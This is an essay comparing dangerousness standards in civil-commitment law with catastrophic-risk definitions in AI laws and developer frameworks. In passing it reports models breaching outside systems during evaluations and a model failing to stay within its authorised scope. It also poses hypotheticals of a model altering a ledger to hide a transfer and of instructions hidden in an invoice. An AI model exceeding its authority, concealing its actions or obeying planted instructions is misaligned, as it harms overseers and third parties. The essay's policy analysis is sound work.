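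That result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it comes from the developer and covers only one kind of temptation. If OpenAI ran 100 tests and the model made no attempts, its true rate could still be up to about 3 percent, or 30 attempts in 1,000 runs.

The reply is more convincing if the record of incidents belongs to the developer rather than to a single model. A successor model could behave better even if the developer has not repaired its monitoring or its test environments, and a fault in either could affect every model it trains. A rule could therefore require a developer to suspend similar work on all its models when one of them gains unauthorised access to an outside system, until it has found and corrected the cause. This rule would supplement capability thresholds, which are still needed for the first dangerous model.

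That clause would still be too narrow if other developers worked in similar ways. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. Washington counts equivalent offences from other states because a person who is dangerous in one state is still dangerous in another. For AI, the better reason to count another company's incident is that both companies may have made the same mistake, and requiring a company to check for it would be much less burdensome than requiring it to stop.

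## Violent conduct and the behaviour of the model itself

Many commitment statutes depend on what the person did, whether or not it was a listed offence or led to a criminal charge. Suppose a man with a mental disorder throws a brick at his neighbour and misses. He has no qualifying offence under Washington's law on sexually violent predators, and a prosecutor may never charge him. Under a conduct-based statute, a court can still treat the throw as evidence that he will hurt someone.

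Such a definition can cover people whom a list of offences would miss, but almost any strange behaviour could count unless the drafter specifies how serious and how recent the conduct must be, and what kind of harm it must point to. Anyone who wants to restrict an AI model for its behaviour as well as its capabilities has to make the same choices.

### The recent-overt-act rule

In October 1971 two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard outside her home in West Allis, Wisconsin, and took her to a mental health centre. A judge extended her detention several times without notifying her, and she waited 26 days for a full hearing. A staff psychiatrist then testified that she had no current suicidal tendencies and that he knew of no plan to harm anyone else. The only evidence of an earlier suicide attempt was hearsay. The judge committed her for another 30 days and gave no reason except that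 she was mentally ill.

At the time, Wisconsin's statute covered anyone who was mentally ill and "a proper subject for custody and treatment". In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a three-judge federal court read a requirement of danger into those words. Sprecher's opinion required the state to prove an extreme likelihood of immediate harm, based on "a recent overt act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm" to oneself or another person. Lawyers call this the overt-act rule, although a threat alone satisfies it, unlike in Pennsylvania.

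The court also required proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a footnote, Sprecher wrote that even a suicide attempt was not enough unless the person was still in immediate danger at the time of the hearing. The trial judge had given weight to a supposed earlier conviction for making telephone calls to a university, but Sprecher thought it highly questionable whether a conviction could form even part of the basis for civil commitment. Laws built on an index offence rest on nearly the opposite principle.

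A later *Order of Judgment* in the same case dropped the word "overt" and required a finding of danger based "at minimum" on a recent act, attempt or threat. One of these is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient. In *Suzuki v. Alba*, a federal court in Hawaii followed *Lessard* and struck down a provision that did not require a recent act.

The U.S. District Court, N.D. Illinois, however, upheld a statute that did not require a recent overt act in *United States Ex Rel. Mathew v. Nelson* (1978). The court observed that no study had tried to measure how much such an act improves predictions of danger. Such a study would be very hard to do, because researchers would have to follow people who remained free after a court had found them dangerous.

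Doctors objected that the rule made them wait too long. Treffert, a Wisconsin psychiatrist, particularly criticised the requirement that harm be "immediate" in *Dying with Their Rights On* (1974). He argued that more and more troubled patients were dying while the law protected their civil liberties. His criticism is strongest for people who decline slowly, because someone who gradually stops eating may never commit an overt act.

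### The definitions in Wisconsin and Arizona

The Wisconsin Legislature now recognises five kinds of danger in section 51.20 of its statutes. Two closely follow *Lessard*. A person is dangerous to themselves if recent threats or attempts show a substantial probability of suicide or serious bodily harm. A person is dangerous to others if recent violent behaviour shows a substantial probability of physical harm, or if a recent overt act, attempt or threat puts others in reasonable fear of it.

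The other three grounds partly address Treffert's objection. They cover seriously impaired judgment, failure to meet basic needs, and inability to make an informed choice about treatment when the person would deteriorate without it. Under all three, a court can consider omissions as well as acts, so a person who stops eating can qualify.

Wisconsin doesn't define "recent", whereas one of Pennsylvania's tests uses a limit of 30 days. For some defendants whose fitness to stand trial is in doubt, Wisconsin counts anything they did during or after the alleged offence as recent. For a patient already in treatment, the state can replace the recent act with a treatment record showing that the person would probably qualify for commitment if treatment stopped.

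The exception for patients makes sense because medication or a locked door may be the only reason a person on a ward behaves well. Similarly, a model may have a clean record only because filters block most dangerous requests and staff watch every action, so a developer also has to test it without those safeguards.

Arizona's definition is less specific about conduct. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-4501. Definitions*, a person is "dangerous" if, because of a mental illness, defect or disability, their "continued behavior can reasonably be expected" to result in serious physical harm or death to another person. A mental health expert's opinion must support the prediction. "Continued" implies that some relevant behaviour has already occurred, but the definition does not require or describe a recent act.

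Arizona's procedure requires both evidence of a past offence and a forecast of the defendant's behaviour. The state's definition of "dangerous" applies to defendants who are unfit to stand trial and unlikely to recover within the time allowed. According to the Arizona Administrative Office of the Courts' *Dangerous Defendant Process* (2024), the defendant must be charged with one of a list of serious offences, such as murder, kidnapping or armed robbery. A judge first decides whether there is strong evidence that the defendant committed the act. The state must then prove beyond reasonable doubt, at a separate trial, that the defendant is dangerous.

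Arizona's drafters considered more specific wording. The Arizona Legislature's *AZ SB1412* (2016) would have required the person to be "a threat to public safety", a term that Arizona now defines by the crime charged. The Senate's version of the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1310* (2022) covered anyone likely to commit or attempt homicide or a sexually violent offence, or to cause or attempt serious physical injury. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1310* shows that the final version dropped both the named offences and the attempts. The law therefore may not cover a defendant who is likely to commit a sexual offence without causing serious physical harm, although the Senate's version did. It also may not cover a defendant who keeps attacking people but is too frail to injure them badly.

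The definitions also differ in the harms they cover.

| Definition | Damage to property | Psychological harm | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lessard* | Not mentioned | Unclear, because "substantial harm" has no stated kind | Yes, if further harm is imminent |
| Wisconsin, section 51.20 | No | Only the person's own, under the ground on treatment decisions | Yes |
| Arizona, section 13-4501 | No | No | No |

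Arizona covers self-harm elsewhere, in its law on ordinary civil commitment, which can apply to people who face no criminal charge. That law defines "danger to self" and "danger to others" separately.

Property damage can be evidence of danger to people. If a man smashes his neighbour's windows while she hides inside, a Wisconsin court could find that his violence puts her in reasonable fear of serious physical harm. That finding would be harder to make if he burned down an empty shed in a field. Hawaii went further and let courts commit people for being dangerous to property. In *Suzuki v. Yuen* (1980), a federal appeals court rejected that clause because it covered any property, so a threat to shoot a trespassing dog could be enough to commit someone.

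### Why courts rejected the "ordinary case"

A drafter can also define violence by the risk that a type of crime usually carries. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down two federal definitions of this kind, one in a case about a prison sentence (*Johnson v. United States*, 2015) and the other in a case about a deportation (*Sessions v. Dimaya*, 2018).

Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun illegally. The minimum sentence rose to 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony", and prosecutors counted Johnson's conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as one. The definition included any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Despite the word "conduct", under earlier decisions judges had to ignore what the defendant actually did, imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how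 risky that was.

The justices held that this clause was too vague to enforce. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that judges had no reliable way to identify the ordinary case and no clear standard for how much risk was enough. He gave the example of an ordinary burglar, who might enter an occupied home at night or an empty one by day. The Court had already tried to apply the clause in four cases without settling on a consistent method.

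Suppose that nobody is at home in 80 of every 100 burglaries, and that burglars injure someone in 5 of the other 20. Nobody is injured in the most common kind of burglary, but burglaries as a whole carry a 5 percent risk of injury. The clause did not specify which of these was the ordinary case, or whether 5 percent was a "serious potential risk".

James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, had two convictions for burglary in California. The government tried to deport him under a definition that covered any felony which "by its nature" involved a substantial risk of physical force against people or property. The justices struck down this clause too, five to four, for essentially the same reasons.

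Both statutes had another clause, which the decisions left in place. It covers crimes that have as an element "the use, attempted use, or threatened use of physical force". The statute in Johnson's case required force against a person, while the one in Dimaya's case also covered force against property. A judge applying this clause reads the legal definition of the earlier crime and does not have to estimate risk. But the judge doesn't consider what the person actually did either. If a man beat his victim but pleaded guilty to a crime that people can commit without force, the conviction doesn't count.

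Scalia also wrote that the decision did not cast doubt on laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. Commitment statutes are therefore less open to a vagueness challenge, because the judge assesses a particular person. Constitutional limits on vague laws do not apply to a company's voluntary policy, but the policy can have the same drafting problem. A clause restricting any model "of a type that ordinarily poses a serious risk" would leave evaluators to imagine a typical model with a typical user. They can avoid this by testing the actual model.

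### Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

California's Senate Bill 53 brings the language of conduct into AI law through its definition of "catastrophic risk". As a California Assembly analysis of the bill explains, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to mass harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses) in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

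- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by engaging in certain conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The conduct in the second item is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Under the statute, a route matters only if it could lead to mass harm, so a model that might steal $100 from one customer does not pose a catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* instead lists the mass harm and the three routes as four alternatives.

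California uses conduct to describe the harm that a developer should foresee, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before it has engaged in any such conduct. A Wisconsin court, by contrast, treats a past act as evidence of danger.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses almost the same wording as California's law. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as the same. Wiley's summary leaves out extortion, probably for brevity, and adds that a model must evade control in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". If those words are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, the definition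 is circular.

The list of four crimes leaves gaps. Suppose a model running a refinery ignores repeated warnings, and the resulting fire destroys $1.2 billion of property but injures nobody. A human operator might be guilty of recklessly causing a fire, which is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. The event therefore falls outside the definition unless the model also carried out a cyberattack or evaded control.

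New York's original act would have covered more of these cases. It referred to conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it, rather than to a list of crimes. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is a stricter test than the foreseeable and material risk in California's law.

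### What the model would have to intend

All four crimes on California's list require a state of mind as well as an act. Murder requires malice, which can include consciously disregarding a danger to life. Theft generally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property permanently. Nobody has established that a model can have malice or intent, so a court would have to decide what effect the words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" have.

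If a model that operates a bank's payment system moved $2 billion of customers' money into the wrong account, a court might hold that this cannot be theft because the model has no mind in the legal sense. But that reading would make the comparison with a human pointless. At the other extreme, a court might assume guilty intent from the transfer alone, which would make every large accounting error theft and many fatal malfunctions murder.

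A better reading is to imagine a person in the model's position, with the same information and taking the same steps, and to infer that person's intent as a jury would. The result then depends on how the transfer came about:

- If the model misread the currency, a human clerk who made the same mistake would not be a thief.
- If the model wrote in its working notes that it needed the money for a task, then altered the ledger to hide the transfer, a jury would probably find that a human who did this intended to steal.
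- If a criminal hid instructions in an invoice and tricked the model into believing that the bank had approved the payment, a human clerk would be innocent and the criminal guilty.

In the case of the hidden instructions, a criminal was steering the model, but it would be odd to call that "meaningful human oversight". A court might avoid the problem by treating the event as a cyberattack, since California does not require a cyberattack to resemble a human crime.

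Evidence of intent is harder to interpret for a model than for a person, because a model's notes may not accurately reflect what caused its actions. But evaluators, unlike a jury, can run the same model again with a single detail changed. If the model stops taking the money once it has another way to do the task, it was probably taking the money to finish the task. If it still transfers the money, it becomes more likely that the transfers were an error.

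Even on this reading, the definition excludes many accidents. Killing through ordinary carelessness is not murder, so the murder clause would not cover a model that caused deaths by failing to notice a danger. New York's original reference to gross negligence would have covered the worst of these failures. California's choice seems too narrow for a law about preventing catastrophes, because a careless system can harm people as badly as a malicious one.

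### Propensity as a ground for restriction

A developer assessing the risk from a model's own behaviour has to consider whether the model would do something harmful as well as whether it could. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings addresses both. Anthropic says it covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. The concern is that such a system could make a later catastrophe much more likely if something turned it towards that end.

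This wording applies to any model in a position where misalignment could be disastrous, even without proof that the model is misaligned. This is sensible because signs of misalignment may be rare or hidden. Propensity then matters in judging how much risk remains. A model with access to a company's security systems needs much stronger evidence of good behaviour than the same model drafting letters.

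OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra rested more directly on behaviour. The company had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026 but shelved the release in September. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, a model told to check one database for errors would exceed its scope if it also changed the settings of another.

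None of the three capability categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers this fault. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards despite its Critical cyber rating, then held back its successor because of how that model behaved. But the framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with High cyber capability, so the company could take the test results as a sign that those safeguards were inadequate.

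"Reliably" is as vague as "significant" in the biological thresholds. A drafter could replace it with a rate, such as fewer than one serious breach in 1,000 tasks. To be 95 percent confident that a model meets that limit, a tester would need about 3,000 tasks without a serious breach. The tasks would also have to resemble real work, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it.

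The objection in *Mathew*, that nobody had measured whether recent acts improve prediction, need not apply to models. A developer can test many models in closed simulations to see whether those that commit more small breaches also commit more serious ones. If they do, a small breach would be a useful trigger for restriction. Otherwise, a rule based on small breaches would restrict many harmless models and might miss a dangerous one.

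### A capable model and a disobedient one

Two hypothetical models are tested without safeguards. The more capable model completes a simulated network attack in 8 of 10 attempts when a tester tells it to, but never exceeds its instructions in 1,000 ordinary tasks. The less obedient model completes the attack in only 1 of 10 attempts, but exceeds its instructions in 30 of the 1,000 tasks.

A capability threshold set at, say, a 50 percent success rate would restrict a capable model but not one that is merely disobedient. A conduct rule that allowed at most one breach in 100 tasks would do the opposite. Commitment law is much closer to the conduct rule, because courts don't confine peaceful people for being strong enough to kill someone. But other people can make little use of a person's strength without that person's cooperation, whereas a thief can retrain a stolen model. That is a good reason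 to restrict a capable model even if it has broken no rules.

After 1,000 tasks without a breach, the capable model's true breach rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3 percent. Suppose that each model then performs a million tasks, and that every breach is an attempted attack with the same success rate as in the simulation. The disobedient model would make 30,000 attempts and succeed 3,000 times. The capable model could make up to 3,000 attempts and succeed up to 2,400 times. Most real breaches would be far less serious than an attack, but the example shows how high capability can offset a low propensity.

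A drafter can join a capability trigger and a conduct trigger with "or" to cover both a capable model that has not misbehaved and a disobedient model below the capability threshold. Joining the triggers with "and" would cover neither model, because each meets only one of them.

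## How much harm counts as dangerous

A drafter also has to decide how much harm an act or capability must threaten to count as dangerous. Commitment statutes usually require a risk of serious injury to at least one person. The threshold in California's AI law is more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and in OpenAI's framework it is thousands of casualties. The kind of harm also matters, since a definition limited to physical injury excludes financial losses of any size.

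### Physical and psychological injury

California allows a 180-day commitment only if the person poses a danger of "substantial physical harm" to someone else. "Substantial" presumably excludes a slap that leaves no mark, but section 5300 gives no example of a serious enough injury, so a court would have to decide whether a broken finger qualifies. "Physical" excludes fear and distress, however severe, so a man who follows a woman for months until she is afraid to leave her home does not meet this test unless he is also likely to injure her.

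England's rule on extended prison sentences refers to "serious harm", which the Sentencing Code defines as death or serious personal injury, "whether physical or psychological". An offender could meet that test if his future offences were likely to cause a victim lasting psychiatric illness. Canadian law on people found not criminally responsible also counts serious psychological harm, and the conduct that causes it must be criminal but need not be violent.

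The broader definition better reflects what victims suffer, but it makes prediction harder, because the same threats can cause very different psychological injuries in different victims.

### Grave disability and California's SB 43

Some people are in serious danger although they have not attacked or threatened anyone. Many states cover them under "grave disability", which means being unable to meet one's own basic needs because of a mental disorder. The Supreme Court used a similar idea in a footnote to *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, where it counted a person as dangerous to himself if he was helpless to avoid ordinary hazards.

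California's definition used to cover only the needs for food, clothing and shelter. Senate Bill 43, which the governor signed in October 2023, added personal safety and necessary medical care, and extended the definition to people whose only disorder is a severe addiction. Counties could postpone the change until January 2026, and most did.

Suppose a man addicted to methamphetamine sleeps and eats at a shelter but neglects an infected leg wound that will probably cost him the leg. Under the old definition he was not gravely disabled, because he had food, clothing and a bed. He can qualify under the new one if his addiction makes him unable to get medical care. If he understands the risk and refuses surgery, the case is much weaker, because the definition requires that he be unable to get care.

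The main argument for widening the definition, which Treffert made in Wisconsin, is that people often deteriorate slowly. The Cicero Institute campaigns for broader commitment laws across the country. In *Redefine Statutory Definition of Dangerousness*, it favours definitions that recognise declining capacity, such as those in North Carolina and Minnesota. The institute expects earlier treatment to keep people out of jail and off the streets.

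Opponents of SB 43, including the advocacy group Disability Rights California, objected that the state would detain more people who had threatened nobody. They also argued that California was short of treatment places and should expand voluntary care first. A shortage of places considerably weakens the case for the bill, because confining people without treating them would not provide its benefit.

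The drafters also defined one of the two added needs better than the other. Medical care is "necessary" only if a practitioner finds that, without it, an existing physical condition will get seriously worse and is likely to cause serious bodily injury. Personal safety means the ability to survive safely in the community without involuntary detention or treatment. That definition is nearly circular, because a court has to decide whether a person needs to be detained to decide whether it may detain them.

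### What OpenAI and Anthropic count as catastrophic

OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms.

This figure mainly determines which kinds of capability OpenAI tracks. Each tracked category must meet five criteria, including a plausible route to severe harm. Evaluators then compare a model with that category's capability thresholds and do not have to estimate how many people it might kill. A model can therefore reach the High cyber threshold even if each attack it makes possible would cause much less than severe harm.

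Anthropic gives no general figure. In a footnote, it explains that "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning of the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deals with statutory definitions like California's in separate compliance documents. The policy is more specific about novel weapons, which count only if they could cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A new weapon that could kill 10,000 people would meet OpenAI's figure but fall far below that scale.

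Anthropic avoids false precision by not specifying a number of deaths, since nobody can forecast whether an attack would kill 900 people or 1,100. But outsiders can't tell whether the company would regard an event that killed 5,000 people as catastrophic. A figure can be useful even when forecasts are rough, because it shows whether a company is worried about hundreds of deaths or millions.

### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

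*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if it involves both a large harm from a single incident and one of the three routes already described: help with a weapon, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or evasion of control.

The law's threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The law does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether psychological injury counts. Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data may count as well as destroyed machines.

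California excludes several kinds of harm:

- Information from a model does not count if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model.
- The lawful activity of the federal government does not count.
- Harm that a model causes in combination with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it.
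- A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

The exclusion for public information sets a fairly strict baseline. A developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer, because the comparison is with sources other than foundation models. A model that combines scattered research papers into one set of instructions may also fall outside the exclusion, since nobody has published the combined version. There may be a loophole, though, because if someone posts a model's dangerous answer on a public forum, another developer could argue that the forum is a source other than a foundation model.

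The exclusion for combined software adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property", according to another California Assembly analysis. The final law covers attacks that harm fewer people, but its wording on money may be narrower. If an attack closed a port for a month and shippers lost $1.5 billion in sales, the older phrase might have covered their losses. The final law's phrase, "damage to, or loss of, property", probably would not.

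An earlier version of California's bill, SB 1047, set a lower figure. It covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Johnson notes in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. LawAI reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, described it as more focused on liability and SB 53 as more focused on transparency. SB 53's higher figure would have made more sense in SB 1047, because being liable for a moderate risk burdens a developer much more than reporting on it.

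The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, also has California's exclusions, including the one for losses in share value. The original version set the threshold at 100 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

### "Systemic risk" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example through the many products that other companies build on one model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or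 amount of financial damage.

This definition covers kinds of harm that California leaves out, such as widespread discrimination, which violates people's rights without destroying property. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum for "significant". A developer can't tell from the definition alone whether a flaw that wrongly denies loans to 1,000 people is a systemic risk.

### A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property

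Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model to attack several hundred companies over one weekend. The group chooses the targets, and the model finds the software flaws and writes the code. The attack doesn't kill or injure anyone, but it destroys data and equipment worth $2 billion.

| Definition | Harm to people | Financial harm | Does it cover this attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California commitment, section 5300 | Substantial physical harm to another person | None | No |
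| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No general figure | No figure | Almost certainly not |
| California and New York, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | Probably not, because people directed it |
| California's vetoed SB 1047 | Mass casualties | At least $500 million | Yes, if the targets were critical infrastructure |
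| EU, "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | Probably |

The commitment statute would not apply even if a person with a mental disorder had carried out the whole attack alone, because nobody was in physical danger. The losses from the attack, at 1 percent of $200 billion, are also far too small to meet OpenAI's definition. But the model that made the attack possible might well meet the company's High cyber threshold, which depends on what a model can do and not on the losses from one attack.

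California's result is the most surprising, because the damage is twice the required amount. But the law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and here the criminals chose the targets and directed the work. They clearly intervened, even if one argues that only a responsible person's oversight is "meaningful". Bypassing the model's safeguards would not obviously bring the attack under the law either, since the users, rather than the model, would have evaded the developer's control.

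SB 53 would cover the attack if the criminals had given the model one general instruction and left it to work alone for the weekend, provided a court did not treat that instruction as meaningful intervention. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering models that gave precise instructions for an attack as well as models that carried one out. SB 53's narrower wording fits poorly with its findings, in which legislators mention malicious use and list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers. An attack that causes $2 billion of damage goes well beyond the ordinary computer crime that legislators may have wanted to leave to criminal law.

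In Europe, a developer would have to assess the risk of such attacks because the attack threatens public security and the model's cyber skills made it possible. The definition does not determine whether that risk is acceptable.

### Slow harm and harm with many causes

The words "single incident" in SB 53 exclude much of the harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a model working without oversight steals $200 from each of 10 million bank accounts over a year. The total is $2 billion, and each transfer would be theft if a human had made it. But if each theft is a separate incident, the largest incident is $200. A court might treat the whole scheme as one incident because one model carried it out by one method, but SB 53 does not define "incident".

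Legislators had a good reason to limit the threshold to a "single incident". If a model has 200 million users and its bad advice costs each of them an average of $10 a year, the total is $2 billion a year. Without the limit, almost any popular model that could contribute to the listed crimes might eventually exceed the threshold through many small cases. A better compromise would be to add up the harm from a series of related acts with a common cause within, say, 12 months. Related thefts would then count together, but unrelated thefts by different users would not. SB 1047 did something similar for cyberattacks by referring to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

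One of OpenAI's five criteria is that severe harm must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy in practice, so a slow harm can qualify if nobody can stop it once it has begun. This seems a better test than California's, because the main reason to treat slow harm differently is that people usually have time to respond. SB 43 moved California's civil commitment law in the opposite direction from the state's AI law, extending commitment to more cases of gradual decline.

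"Materially contribute" applies to harm with several causes. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest this as a minimum test for AI models, but warn that the test alone would include a huge number of marginal contributions. The word "materially" should exclude most of these. For example, the model in the $2 billion attack would have contributed materially if it had found the flaw that let the criminals in, but not if it had only corrected the spelling in a ransom note.

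The wording also works better than "uniquely enable", the phrase in Meta's first framework, when criminals could have used a rival model. If two models could each have found the flaw, neither was necessary, but the one the criminals used still made a material contribution. The wording works less well when many models each contribute a little. If criminals used 40 models for small parts of an attack, a court could find that none of them contributed materially, even though the attack would have been impossible without AI.

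### Limits on the probability of harm

None of these definitions specifies how likely the harm must be. California requires a "foreseeable and material risk", which could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Koessler and her co-authors propose that developers and regulators define risk thresholds, which are the highest acceptable probabilities of given amounts of harm.

Other industries have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For British nuclear plants, the annual risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators with a risk between two such limits must reduce it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

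A regulator might decide that releasing an AI model must not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose analysts expect 20 serious attempts a year. Without the model, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the yearly risk is about 0.2 percent. If the model raises the chance to 3 in 10,000, the yearly risk rises to about 0.6 percent. The increase of 0.4 percentage points is four times the limit, so the developer could not release the model as it stood.

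If safeguards then stopped the model from helping with 90 percent of the attempts, the increase would fall to about 0.04 points and the developer could release the model. But nobody knows the number of attempts well, and if there were really 200 a year, the increase would be about 0.4 points again, even with the safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues regard this unreliability as the main argument against risk thresholds. Developers have little data on past failures and lack much of the information that governments hold about possible attackers. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. Even with good estimates, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly probability of anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

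However, a risk threshold concerns the harm itself, while a capability is only an indirect sign of it. A risk threshold also lets a developer apply the same standard to biological and cyber risks, and makes it harder to decide after testing that whatever risk was found is acceptable. The authors therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. In the example, with 20 attempts and no safeguards, the limit of 0.1 percentage points allows a model to raise each attempt's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. Evaluators could then look for the capabilities that would give attackers that much help. This is a sensible use of rough estimates because it exposes the assumptions behind a capability threshold without making each release depend on the estimates.

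A drafter must also decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together. If ten developers each released a model that added 0.04 points, every model would pass a per-model limit, but the total increase would be about 0.4 points. Koessler and her co-authors warn that if companies include the expected risk from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

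As of 2026, neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy states an acceptable probability of harm, nor do the California and New York laws. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest, requiring signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts this with the usual practice of estimating only capabilities. However, signatories can give the estimate in words, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, and they must still define their risk tiers by capability, with risk estimates as an optional addition.

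The code also lets each company choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company has to choose in advance, so it can't relax its standard just before a release. But two companies could accept very different risks and both comply. Koessler and her co-authors argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, because the public bears the risk.

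## Which people, models and developers are covered

A definition of danger applies only to the people or models that a rule covers. A sane man with no criminal record may be more dangerous than anyone in a psychiatric hospital, but a court can't commit him. Similarly, California law may never require a developer to assess a model for catastrophic risk if the developer trained it with less computing power than the law's threshold.

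Coverage under civil commitment law depends mainly on whether a person has a mental disorder, while coverage under AI laws depends mostly on training compute and the developer's revenue. Legislators use compute as a rough sign of how capable a model is, and therefore how dangerous it might be. The mental disorder requirement instead limits the state's power. A state can confine people with a mental disorder for what they might do, but it normally has to convict anyone else of a crime first.

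### Terry Foucha's return to hospital

Terry Foucha entered a married couple's home in Louisiana with a revolver, chased them out and fired at the police. In October 1984 a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Four years later the hospital's superintendent recommended his release, and a panel there reported no evidence of mental illness since his admission.

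A doctor testified that Foucha had probably had a temporary drug-induced psychosis. He still had an antisocial personality, which the doctor did not regard as a mental disease, and he had been in several altercations at the hospital. The doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that he was harmless. Louisiana required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous, so the doctor's hesitation was enough to send him back.

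In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4. It held that a state may keep someone in hospital after an insanity acquittal only while he is both mentally ill and dangerous. Justice Byron White wrote that Louisiana's reasoning would also let a state hold any convict with a personality disorder after he had served his sentence. The Court had previously allowed the detention of dangerous people awaiting trial, but the law in that case applied only to serious charges, put the burden of proof on the government and limited how long detention could last.

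The dissenters stressed that the case had begun with a crime. White replied that states release sane offenders when their sentences end, even if they are very likely to be dangerous. He thought it strange to indefinitely hold a man who had not known right from wrong. This reply is convincing, though the ruling may be narrower than it looks. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, wrote that a state might be able to detain a sane acquittee under a law that matched the type and length of detention to the continuing danger.

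### Serious difficulty in controlling behaviour

Who is covered depends on how a legislature defines disorder. Kansas's law on sexually violent predators covers people with a "mental abnormality or personality disorder". Michael Crane had exposed himself to two women, assaulted one of them and threatened to rape her. He was diagnosed with exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder. Louisiana had not claimed that Foucha's antisocial personality was a mental illness, whereas Kansas could rely on Crane's similar diagnosis.

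In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the state must prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", enough to distinguish the person from a dangerous but typical repeat offender. The Court rejected both Kansas's argument that it did not have to prove any lack of self-control and Crane's argument that the state had to prove a complete lack.

The justices did not define "serious". In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia mockingly asked whether a judge should tell jurors to decide if Crane was unable to control himself "3 times out of 10". He also pointed out that a man with perfect self-control could be dangerous if he had the delusion that every woman welcomed his advances.

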